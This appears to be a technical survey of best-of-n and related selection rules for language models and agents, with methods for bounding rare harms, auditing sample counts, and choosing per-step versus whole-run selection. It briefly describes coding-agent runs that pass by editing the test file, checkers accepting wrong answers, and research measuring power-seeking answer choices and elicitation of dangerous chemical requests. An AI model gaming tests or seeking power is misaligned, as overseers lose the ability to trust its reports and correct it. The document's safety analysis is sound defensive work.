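*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) keeps the rule of taking the highest-scoring output but first lowers the scores of outputs that look unfamiliar. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where developers encourage an agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching situations that a trained network predicts badly. The paper's method, called caution, uses the same prediction error as a penalty.

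It starts from the reward model's internal features, the list of numbers that one of its layers computes for each prompt and answer. A small second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those features from ordinary answers by the reference policy, so it needs prompts but no quality labels. It should then be accurate on familiar answers and inaccurate on unusual ones. At inference time, the software returns the candidate with the highest

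score − λ · (prediction error)².

The extra computation is about as much as running the reward model again.

Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the reference policy and OASST as the main scorer, after training the predictor only on GSM8K prompts. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Score only | Penalty only | Score and penalty |
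|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination beats best-of-512 by 9.6 points and best-of-n with the best possible n by 3.3 points. The paper's headline gain of 15.5 percent is relative and compares the new rule's peak with best-of-n at its worst.

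On the two less familiar benchmarks, the penalty alone did better than the combination, apparently because the scorer was so poor there that giving it any weight hurt performance. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combination still lost 7.5 points between its peak and n = 512. An operator therefore can't assume that a λ tuned on one task will be strong enough on another.

The predictor is also hard to tune, because making it more accurate can make it worse at flagging unusual answers. The larger versions reproduced the reward model's features about twice as accurately as the small ones but gave lower accuracy at n = 512, because they had become good at predicting the features of unusual answers too. The choice of features matters as well. When the predictor learned the output of a random network instead, accuracy at n = 512 never rose above 74.9 percent.

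Part of the gain may come from formatting. On one question, the scorer ranked a long wrong answer that did not follow the required format near the top of 1,000 candidates, and caution moved it close to the bottom. On another, caution raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from near the bottom to first place. A simple format check might have caught the wrong answer. The theory covers only a linear model under strong assumptions. The main experiments use one small reference model and do not include InferenceTimePessimism.

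Caution also doesn't cap the likelihood ratio below n, so an overrated output that looks familiar can still become up to n times more likely. The method requires access to the reward model's internals, so it can't be used with test suites or with judges behind a commercial interface.

### Which rule to use

Every setting in the table except the plain vote needs calibration with trusted scores. The cap for soft best-of-n assumes scores between 0 and 1.

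| Situation | Rule | Pressure setting | Ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calibrated n is small and there is no reason to draw more | Best-of-n | n | n |
| Many candidates are available and rare, serious failures are the main worry | Random pick from the top k of m | m/k | m/k |
| The scorer is reliable at the top and the operator wants fine control | Soft best-of-n | λ | The smaller of n and e^λ |
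| Best-of-2 already pushes too hard | Best-of-Poisson | μ | μ + 1 |
| Quality has many levels and the scorer's average error is known | InferenceTimePessimism | β | About 1 + (R − average score)/β |
| Answers are short, no good scorer exists and the most common answer is usually right | Majority voting | None | 1/p for the most common answer at large n |
| Answers are short and the scorer is useful | Frequency cutoff, then the highest score | Cutoff | About 1/cutoff at large n |
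| Outputs are long, the scorer is weak and typical outputs are acceptable | Similarity to other candidates | β | n |
| The reward model's internals are available and new prompts resemble the predictor's training prompts | Caution | λ | n |

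## Limiting rare harms, in one decision and over a long task

Nearly all the settings for these rules need calibration with trusted scores. An operator without such scores can still set n if they can recognize the harm they want to avoid and decide how often to tolerate it. This method works with any scorer because it assumes the worst case, that the scorer always ranks harmful outputs first.

### From a tolerated rate of harm to a sample count

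Let p be the probability that a single unselected output is harmful. Best-of-n can return a harmful output only if at least one of the n candidates is harmful, and the probability of that is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

For other selection rules, the ratio cap replaces n in the bound. The bound holds for each prompt separately, so it also holds on average across prompts, even if some are riskier than others.

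Suppose the web shop's model will make 100,000 decisions this year, and the operator tolerates at most 0.1 expected harms. That allows one harm per million decisions. With n = 10, the reference policy's own rate can be at most one in 10 million. In general, for D decisions and H tolerated harms,

n ≤ H / (D · p).

The operator then needs evidence that p is low enough. If N independent samples are all harmless, the operator can be 95 percent confident that p is at most about 3/N, because at any higher rate there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no harm. To show with this confidence that p is at most one in 10 million, the operator needs about 30 million harmless samples.

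| Sample count (n) | Highest acceptable p | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 4 | 1 in 4 million | 12 million |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

A million harmless samples are not enough to justify even n = 1 here, because the true rate of harm could still be three in a million. At that rate, the expected number of harms a year is 0.3 without selection and up to 3 with best-of-10.

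A real audit also takes more work than this. If it finds one harmful output, the bound rises from 3/N to 4.7/N, so n = 10 requires 47 million samples. If the automatic check misses a fifth of harmful outputs, even an audit that finds none needs 37.5 million. If the check wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, people have about 30,000 outputs to read.

The operator can cut the checking to a tenth by splitting the 30 million samples into 3 million groups of ten, having the scorer pick one from each group, and checking only the picks. If all 3 million picks are harmless, best-of-10 itself does harm at most once in a million decisions. This result applies only to that scorer and that n, while checking all 30 million samples covers any scorer.

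A filter that blocks harmful candidates before selection also reduces the number of samples needed, because only the harmful outputs it misses can be selected. Showing that p is at most one in 100,000 takes 300,000 samples with no harmful outputs. Showing that the filter misses at most one harmful output in 100 requires it to catch every one of 300 harmful test outputs. The product of these rates is one in 10 million, which is what n = 10 requires. The combined confidence is about 90 percent, since either bound could be wrong. The weak point is the test set, which has to resemble the harmful outputs the model would really produce.

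### Estimating rates too low to sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict rare failures from much smaller tests. A prompt that gets a refusal on every try in a test may still produce a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. It is more informative than a single pass or fail because it shows how close each prompt came to causing harm.

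Let Q(m) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in m exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(m) shrinks approximately as a power of m. To make the forecast, they fit this relationship to only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extend it to larger m. For example, suppose the riskiest 1 percent of prompts have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1 percent above 10⁻⁵. Then −log₁₀ Q(m) has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. If it keeps shrinking by a sixth for each tenfold increase in m, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed 10^−4.2, and one in 100,000 will exceed 10^−3.5, or about three in 10,000.

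They tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. Across all settings, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts' scores. It also did much better than the baseline at forecasting how often different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned answers, such as power-seeking ones, on multiple-choice questions.

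The forecast closest to what an operator needs estimates the chance of at least one harmful output when each prompt gets one answer. When made from 1,000 test prompts, it was off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. To allow for an error that large, an operator would have to divide n by 20, which usually leaves too few samples to select from. The forecast is therefore better for showing that a planned n is too high than for proving that it is safe.

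Most of these tests computed the probability of one exact harmful text, so they missed the same instructions worded differently. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked each one for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were still accurate, but the test required at least a million answers.

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that the test set is large enough to show how the riskiest prompts behave. Jones and colleagues tested it only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set. They point out that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, which would break the first assumption. An agent can break it without an attacker, because its earlier actions become part of its later prompts, so selection that changes those actions also changes the prompts.

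Other research estimates rare probabilities from the model's internal workings. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares several methods on small models. Some use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the rare output and then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. These had lower average losses than methods that use activations, the numbers a network computes before producing its output. However, Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the scoring involved a calibration step that requires the true probabilities, which an operator wouldn't have. They also found that for the rarest outputs the search often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero, which taken literally would allow any n.

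Their own method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. The software starts with a population of activations and scores how close each one comes to producing the target output.
2. It keeps the activations above a threshold and records what fraction survived.
3. It copies the survivors and moves the copies around at random, keeping them above the threshold and close to typical activations.
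4. It raises the threshold and repeats the process until the survivors produce the target output, then multiplies the recorded fractions.

If one activation in ten is kept each round, seven rounds reach a probability of one in 10 million. A population of 1,000 then needs about 7,000 scores, plus the random moves, instead of millions of samples. The random moves follow a fitted model of what activations usually look like, so any mismatch between that model and real activations biases the estimate.

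Parulekar and Liu tested the method on probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An operator choosing n should prefer overestimates, which only reduce selection, to underestimates, which allow more harm than intended. Neither method can yet estimate p for an agent, because both estimate the chance that a small model's top choice is one particular token. Deleting a customer's records takes many tokens, and the harm depends on what is in the database.

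### Selecting whole runs or single steps

An agent that takes 50 steps can use best-of-4 in two ways. The software can run four complete episodes and keep the best one, or draw four candidate actions at every step and carry out the best. Either way, the model generates 200 steps.

| | Best-of-4 on whole episodes | Best-of-4 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Steps generated | 200 | 200 |
| Ratio cap for a whole sequence of actions | 4 | 4⁵⁰, about 10³⁰ |
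| KL divergence, at most | 0.64 nats | 31.8 nats |

Ratio caps multiply across steps and KL divergences add, so 50 steps of up to 0.636 nats each can total 31.8 nats. A single best-of-n decision would need about 180 trillion candidates to reach that divergence.

How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose one bad step does all the damage, such as deleting the orders table, and that without selection the probability of that step is at most p in every state the agent reaches. With best-of-4 selection at each of 50 steps, the chance of harm over the episode is at most 50 × 4 × p, or 200p. Selecting the best of 4 whole episodes gives the same bound, because an unselected episode does harm with probability at most 50p, and best-of-4 can multiply that by at most 4.

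The condition about every state is hard to check because an audit of unselected runs covers the states that the reference policy usually visits, and selecting at each step can take the agent to others. Suppose the agent can delete orders only from an administrator's console, and opening the console takes five consecutive steps, each with a 10 percent chance. The reference policy opens the console once in 100,000 episodes and then deletes orders 1 percent of the time, so it does harm once in 10 million episodes. If the scorer favors each of these actions, best-of-4 at each step raises the 10 percent chances to 34 percent and the 1 percent chance to 3.9 percent. Harm then occurs about once in 5,300 episodes, or 1,900 times as often. With best-of-4 on whole episodes, it would occur at most 4 times as often.

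Auditing whole episodes avoids this problem but is expensive. If each of the web shop's 100,000 decisions were a 50-step episode, best-of-4 would need 12 million clean episodes. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cost of 72 cents per run of its computer-use agent. At that price, the audit would cost about $8.6 million.

### Harm built from ordinary steps

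Other harms build up over many steps, none of which is bad on its own. Suppose an agent adjusts the price of a $100 item 50 times, and the reference policy is equally likely to raise it or cut it by 5 percent each time. The scorer counts sales, so it always gives a cut the higher score.

| Selection | Share of steps that cut the price | Typical final price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $94 |
| Best-of-4 on whole episodes | 57% | $65 |
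| Best-of-4 at each step | 94% | $11 |

Each 5 percent cut is an ordinary action that would pass an audit of single steps. Selection at each step makes no cut even twice as likely as before, but it leads to a final price that the reference policy almost never reaches. The cap on how much more likely a whole sequence can become is 4⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful. Selecting among whole episodes also lowers the price, but it can't make any outcome more than four times as likely.

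Taylor anticipated this problem in the original work on quantilizers, which showed, according to MIRI's summary, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent makes a series of decisions. For example, two decisions might each score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely under the reference policy. If a quantilizer with q = 1/8 treats the pair as one decision, it keeps the pairs whose scores add up to at least 1.5, which is an eighth of them. If it treats the decisions separately, it keeps only pairs in which both scores are above 0.875, or one pair in 64. Treating them separately raises the average total score from 1.67 to 1.88, but it also raises the worst-case multiplier on expected harm from 8 to 64.

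Quantilizing each decision multiplies the expected total harm by at most 1/q, however many decisions there are, if their harms add up and no decision affects the situation in the next. This bound can fail when harm depends on the combination of decisions. In one thought experiment, a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, with equal chances under the reference policy. Another computer records each purchase or sale as one bit of a file, then runs the file as a program. No single trade does harm, but a particular sequence of trades could write a dangerous program. The reference policy produces any given sequence of 50 trades about once in a quadrillion attempts. If the scorer favors the next trade in that sequence each time, best-of-4 at each step produces the sequence 4 percent of the time.

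For the same reason, a hundred 99th-percentile actions don't make a 99th-percentile policy. If each action's score is independent and follows a bell curve, a 99th-percentile policy has a total score 2.3 standard deviations above the average total. A hundred actions that each score at the 99th percentile add up to a total 23 standard deviations above it, which the reference policy would essentially never reach.

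### Quantilizing over states

One way around the problem is to randomize over states instead of actions. The grid agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* did this by settling on a random square above a reward threshold, and the paper proves a guarantee for the method. Suppose an agent can reach any state and stay there, at most a fraction f of states show a false reward, and states with high true rewards are common. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 1 − √f, the agent's long-run average loss compared with the best policy is at most

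1 − (1 − √f)².

If one state in 1,000 is faulty, this is about 0.06. Agents that choose the highest apparent reward can lose nearly everything under the same conditions.

Most tasks don't allow an agent to collect reward by staying in one place. Extending the approach to these tasks by choosing at random among high-scoring policies usually gives no good guarantee. If many routes pass through one faulty state, most of the high-scoring policies may exploit the same error in different ways. The proposed solution gives each policy its own set of states, with no overlap, from which it earns its reward. The agent picks one of those states at random and follows the corresponding policy. This requires estimating the value of every fixed policy, and even a 25-square grid with four moves per square has about 10¹⁵ of them. The paper describes the design as unsuitable for practical use.

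The warning matters for coding agents because choosing at random among the top five of 20 runs doesn't help if all five passed the tests by editing the same test file. An operator could instead group the high-scoring runs by how they passed, choose a group at random and then choose a run within it. If the software requires at least four groups and otherwise refers the choice to a person, no run has more than a one-in-four chance of being chosen, so the ratio cap for 20 runs is 5. This method depends on someone recognizing when two runs used the same trick.

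Quantilal control, a later extension of the quantilizer, limits how often an agent visits each state. It assumes that every state carries an unknown penalty that is never negative, and that these penalties average at most η per step under the reference policy. The agent then maximizes

average reward − η · (largest ratio of its visits to any state to the reference's visits).

The second term is the largest average hidden harm the agent could do, because in the worst case all the harm is in the state whose visits increased most. The best policy doesn't need to remember earlier states. If future rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step, the policy doesn't need to know the step number either, and software can find it in a reasonable time.

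In the price example, the price ends below $20 in about three episodes per million under the reference, but in nearly all episodes under best-of-4 at each step. A ratio cap of 4 on the final price would allow this in only about 11 episodes per million. This fits the insulin simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, where limiting the states reached worked much better than limiting actions.

Quantilal control needs a finite list of states and a full model of how actions lead from one state to another. A language agent's state includes every file and message it has seen, so nobody can write that list. The method also assigns penalties to single states, so it would miss the trading agent's program unless each state recorded all the trades so far. A rougher version is still practical, in which the operator tracks a few quantities, such as prices, money spent, records changed and permissions held,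 and stops the agent when one of them leaves the range seen in unselected runs.

Another proposal has the agent quantilize over short intervals, aiming each time only for a situation that a person would rate highly at the end of the interval. The agent then has no long-term goal to work toward in small steps. In chess, such an agent could play much better than the person, though not as well as an unrestricted program. But the person can misjudge a position, and over many intervals the agent may come to rely on those mistakes.

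### Agents that choose among complete runs

Choosing among whole runs can work well in recent systems. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent ten times on each of 361 OSWorld tasks, which are everyday jobs on an Ubuntu computer. A model compared screenshots from before and after each action and described what had changed. A judge model then used these descriptions to choose one of the ten runs. With GPT-5, the success rate rose from 62.6 percent for a single run to 69.9 percent. With five runs from GPT-5 and five from Claude Opus 4.5, it reached 72.6 percent, close to the human rate of 72.36 percent.

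Mixing models changes the reference policy. If the two models do harm at different rates, the selected run does harm with probability at most five times the sum of those rates. Adding a riskier model for variety can therefore use up most of the tolerated harm.

They also list a system that selects at each step, which reached 63.4 percent with GPT-5. It used a different underlying agent, so the gap doesn't show how much it matters whether selection happens at each step or among whole runs. They argue that selecting at each step can commit the agent to a hard route when an easier one was available. But selecting among whole runs requires a large step budget. When the total number of steps was small, a single agent did best because dividing the steps among several runs left each too short to finish.

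How the judge compared runs made a large difference. With the weaker GPT-5 Mini, a single run succeeded 49.8 percent of the time. Comparing ten runs side by side raised this to 60.2 percent, but scoring each run separately from 1 to 5 and picking the highest raised it only to 50.4 percent. Results from separate scoring improved slightly at four runs and dropped at around ten.

*SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with stored runs from 14 tasks in areas such as finance, robotics and software engineering. A judge marked each run as a pass or a failure, and the software picked one of the passes at random. A single run succeeded 22.9 percent of the time.

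| Judge | Success with ten runs | Best number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.3% | 9 |
| Majority vote of three models | 31.3% | 5 |
| Agent that can inspect the files | 33.9% | 5 |
| Same agent with refined checking instructions | 45.5% | 10 |

The judges' main error was accepting failed runs that looked plausible. The refined instructions, developed on other tasks, reduced these errors from 105 to 71 out of 203 test cases. With only 14 tasks, the exact position of each peak is uncertain. Both papers measured success but don't report how often the selected runs did harm, so their results can't replace an audit.

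### When trial runs affect the outside world

Discarding a run doesn't undo what it did, so selecting among whole runs is safe only if the trial runs have no outside effects. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues assume that every run starts from the same state and doesn't affect the others. Copying and resetting virtual machines makes this possible for many tasks, but they warn that runs can still interfere with each other through shared online services such as email, cloud storage and shopping carts. In their tests, they left out eight OSWorld tasks that required a Google Drive account.

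The operator also has to apply the winning run to the real system. For code, this is easy because the operator can copy the finished files out of the sandbox. Running the agent again on a live system produces a new, unselected run, which loses the benefit of selection. Replaying the recorded actions is risky if something has changed since, such as the stock level or a customer's address. Selecting at each step avoids these problems because only the chosen action is carried out. This may be the only option for tasks that depend on live services, and the operator then has to limit the whole episode by dividing the budget among the steps.

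### Dividing an episode's budget among its steps

The product of the steps' ratio caps must not exceed the episode's cap. Splitting an episode cap of 16 equally across 50 steps gives each step a cap of 1.057, well below the 2 that best-of-2 requires. The table shows four ways to use a cap of 16.

| Method | Steps generated | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 on whole episodes | 800 | 1.84 nats |
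| Best-of-4 at two steps | 56 | 1.27 nats |
| Best-of-2 at four steps | 54 | 0.77 nats |
| A 5.7 percent chance of best-of-2 at every step | About 53 | 1.8 nats or less |

Spending the budget on a few decisions that shape the rest of the task, such as the first plan, usually makes sense. The operator can also divide the episode into segments, run the candidates for each segment in isolation, and apply only the winner. Best-of-2 on four long segments stays within the cap of 16 while covering all 50 steps. Best-of-4 on five segments of ten steps has a cap of 1,024, far less than the 4⁵⁰ for best-of-4 at every step.

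Steps that can do serious damage should use a single draw, without selection, or wait for a person's approval. For harms caused by one bad step, the expected number per episode is at most the sum of n × p over all the steps, where n is the number of samples and p is the probability that one draw does harm. Suppose 45 steps only read data and have a p of one in a billion, while five steps can change data and have a p of one in a million. Using best-of-4 at every step allows up to about 20 harms per million episodes. Using it only for the reading steps, with one draw for the others, lowers this to about 5. The operator also needs the limit on the whole episode, because some harms are built from a series of ordinary steps, and selection at 45 steps can still multiply the probability of such a series by up to 4⁴⁵.

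The software can enforce that limit with a running total. A cap of 16 allows four doublings; best-of-2 uses one and best-of-4 uses two. Once the agent has used all four, every remaining step gets a single draw. The software can allocate the doublings as the task proceeds, because the cap holds as long as no possible path uses more than four. The total must cover the whole task, including any subagents the agent starts. If it resets with each session, five sessions with a cap of 16 have a combined cap of about a million.

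## What low settings cost

Limiting selection rules out some good outputs that a larger sample would have included. The loss is small when the reference policy usually does well and the scorer is only choosing among decent candidates. It can be very large when the policy rarely succeeds but a checker could reliably detect a success.

### Diminishing returns when scores follow a bell curve

If scores are accurate and follow a bell curve, the best candidate's expected score exceeds the reference policy's average by the amount shown in the table.

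| Candidates | Expected best score (standard deviations above average) | Part gained from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.20 |

Best-of-16 gets more than half the gain of best-of-1,000 with less than 2 percent of the draws. Each doubling of the number of draws adds less gain than the one before, but still doubles the computation and the ratio cap.

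An imperfect scorer shrinks these gains. If score and quality jointly follow a bell curve with correlation r, the gain in quality is r times the gain in score, with both measured in standard deviations. With r = 0.5, going from 16 candidates to 1,000 improves quality by only 0.74 standard deviations. If the scorer's errors don't fit this pattern, quality can fall. A low n therefore sacrifices little quality in work like choosing among drafts of a product description.

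### When a success is rare

The picture is different for a hard problem that an attempt either solves or doesn't. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

| Success rate per attempt (s) | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 250 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 99.7% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 63% | 92% | ~100% |
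| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 10% | 22% | 63% |

While n is well below 1/s, doubling n nearly doubles the chance of success. An operator who stops at four attempts on a problem with s = 0.01 gives up almost all the improvement that repeated sampling could have provided.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured this effect with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent with one attempt. With 250 attempts per bug, it solved 56 percent at least once, compared with 43 percent for the best single-attempt system of the time. The study used each repository's own tests to check the attempts, but an operator fixing a new bug may not have such tests.

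Without a reliable checker, most of the gain disappeared. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.44 percent, but the best result from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found the same gap. Doubling the candidates from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with a correct answer among them from 60.32 to 68.93 percent, but the share for which the software picked a correct one rose only from 37.87 to 37.99 percent.

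More attempts also can't help when s is zero. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, none of the eight Pythia models solved any competitive programming problem, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

### Why an average success rate misleads

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Putting an average success rate into the formula above usually overestimates pass@k. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from the MATH data, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded on 27 percent of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, its pass@10 would have been 96 percent. The actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

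*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives how the share of unsolved problems falls at large k when difficulty varies. If the number of problems with a very low success rate p is proportional to p^(α − 1), the unsolved share is proportional to k^(−α). With α = 0.3, for instance, ten times as many attempts halve the number of unsolved problems.

An operator can't learn α reliably from a few attempts, though. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem don't determine pass@k for any larger k, however many problems the test contains. Suppose a model gets half of all problems right on one attempt each. It might have a 50 percent success rate on every problem, which would make pass@2 75 percent, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest, which would make pass@2 50 percent.

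*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can move pass@1 and pass@256 in opposite directions. A model upgrade can therefore improve single answers while lowering the chance that a large set of samples includes a correct one.

### Many short runs or one long one

Agents can also use extra computation to work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared longer runs with repeated runs on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had a fixed number of tokens per task, either for one run or divided among ten.

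| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Both columns count a task as solved if any submitted answer was good enough, which is equivalent to perfect selection among the answers. Ten runs helped most on questions that required no tools. On the other three benchmarks, ten runs scored higher only near the largest budgets, because a short run often ended before the model had made progress.

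Newer models tended to gain less from the ten runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, though that comparison covers only 12 problems. If the pattern holds, an operator can recover part of the performance lost to a low n by giving the agent more time, but the longer runs need their own audit for harm.

### When wrong answers pass the tests

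Many checkers accept some wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (also known as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), studied what this does to repeated sampling. Let A be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes the tests, and B the probability that it is wrong but passes. If the software returns the first attempt that passes, or picks at random among those that do, the chance of returning a correct answer is

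A/(A + B) · [1 − (1 − A − B)^n].

The bracketed term approaches 1 as n grows, but the fraction in front of it does not change. If one in five passing answers is wrong, more attempts cannot raise the success rate on that problem above 80 percent.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, using the original tests to choose answers and much larger test suites to grade them. Weaker models had lower ceilings. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling, because too many of their programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

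Iyengar confirmed on the same benchmarks that a wrong program from a stronger model is more likely to pass. The rate rose from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible. Suppose a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and 2 percent of its wrong programs pass, while for a strong model the figures are 90 percent and 30 percent. Then about 15 percent of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3 percent of the strong model's.

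### How the cost of a wrong answer sets the best n

Returning a wrong answer is often worse than returning nothing, since a subtle bug may reach customers. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed the tests a penalty between 0 and 8, then varied the number of attempts up to 200. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty it was zero, meaning that the model shouldn't attempt the task. With low penalties, it was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family.

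They explain the pattern with a model of easy and hard tasks. With values based on Llama 3.1 8B, 58 percent of tasks are easy, and the language model gets the easy ones right 87 percent of the time and the hard ones 13 percent of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Net value if an error costs 1 | Net value if an error costs 4 |
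|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | −0.41 |

The first attempt produces a passing program for most easy tasks, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. A program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent when the first pass comes on the second attempt.

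If an error does C times as much harm as a success does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while a passing answer from it would be correct with probability above C/(1 + C). This threshold is 50 percent for C = 1 and 80 percent for C = 4. This stopping rule ignores the price of computation, and including it would end the search sooner.

The measurements come from small programming tasks and old models, so the exact counts shouldn't be used to choose settings for a current system. But the ceiling applies to any checker that accepts wrong answers.

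### Why proof checkers allow much larger counts

In a formal proof language such as Lean, a program checks that every step follows from the axioms. Unless the checker has a bug, wrong proofs don't pass, so B is zero and the ceiling is 100 percent. Stroebl and colleagues exempt such checkers from their argument. If the checker sometimes rejects a good proof, for example because it runs out of time, the software can draw more samples.

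Suppose a model proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts. With a proof checker, sampling 3,000 attempts yields a verified correct proof about 95 percent of the time. If the checker is replaced by a test that also passes one in every 1,000 wrong attempts, about half of the passing attempts are wrong, however many are sampled.

The proof only establishes the formal statement, so that statement has to match what the operator meant. Suppose the operator wants a verified sorting program but requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. A single draw would probably be a real sorting program, but a search through thousands of candidates for the shortest proof may well select the one that returns an empty list. The operator should have people review the statement, and should reject proofs that leave gaps or add axioms. After that, n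 can be as large as the computing budget allows, provided the attempts run in isolation.

### What laboratories have disclosed

Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), which introduced a reasoning mode for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reports that the model reached 84.8 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It did so using computation equivalent to 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model to choose among them. The deployed model did not offer this kind of sampling. For software tasks, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, Anthropic discarded solutions that failed visible regression tests, then picked the best of the rest.

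A note on Claude 4, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, describes "sampling multiple sequences and selecting the single best via an internal scoring model" but gives no sample count. PromptHub's *The Complete Guide to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4* puts the gain at about 7 to 8 percentage points. A small count can produce a similar gain. In All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, five attempts and a trained critic raised an agent's score from 60.6 to 66.4 percent.

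OpenAI sells parallel computation as a product, GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute." The card's description doesn't specify how many samples the setting draws, or whether it selects one or combines several.

OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for the Pro version, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risk. It did not rerun its safety evaluations for the corresponding GPT-5 setting. The LessWrong post *GPT-5s Are Alive* argues that OpenAI should use the Pro setting in its tests for severe risks whenever time permits.

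Choosing the best of n samples can make any given output at most n times likelier. If a Pro setting selected one of 16 samples, it could make a rare harmful output up to 16 times likelier than a test of the ordinary model would suggest. An operator who then ran best-of-4 on the Pro outputs could raise that to 64 times. Because the operator doesn't know how many samples the Pro setting draws, the only safe course is to treat that setting as the reference policy and measure its harm rate directly.

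### Pressure to raise the settings

Published comparisons favor models scored with large sample counts. Weights & Biases' *Evaluating Claude 3.7 Sonnet* lists Claude at 84.8 percent on GPQA and xAI's Grok 3 Beta at 84.6 percent, but Grok's score came from a majority vote over 64 samples. The 0.2-point difference is therefore weak evidence of which model gives better single answers. A laboratory that published only single-attempt scores would look weaker than both.

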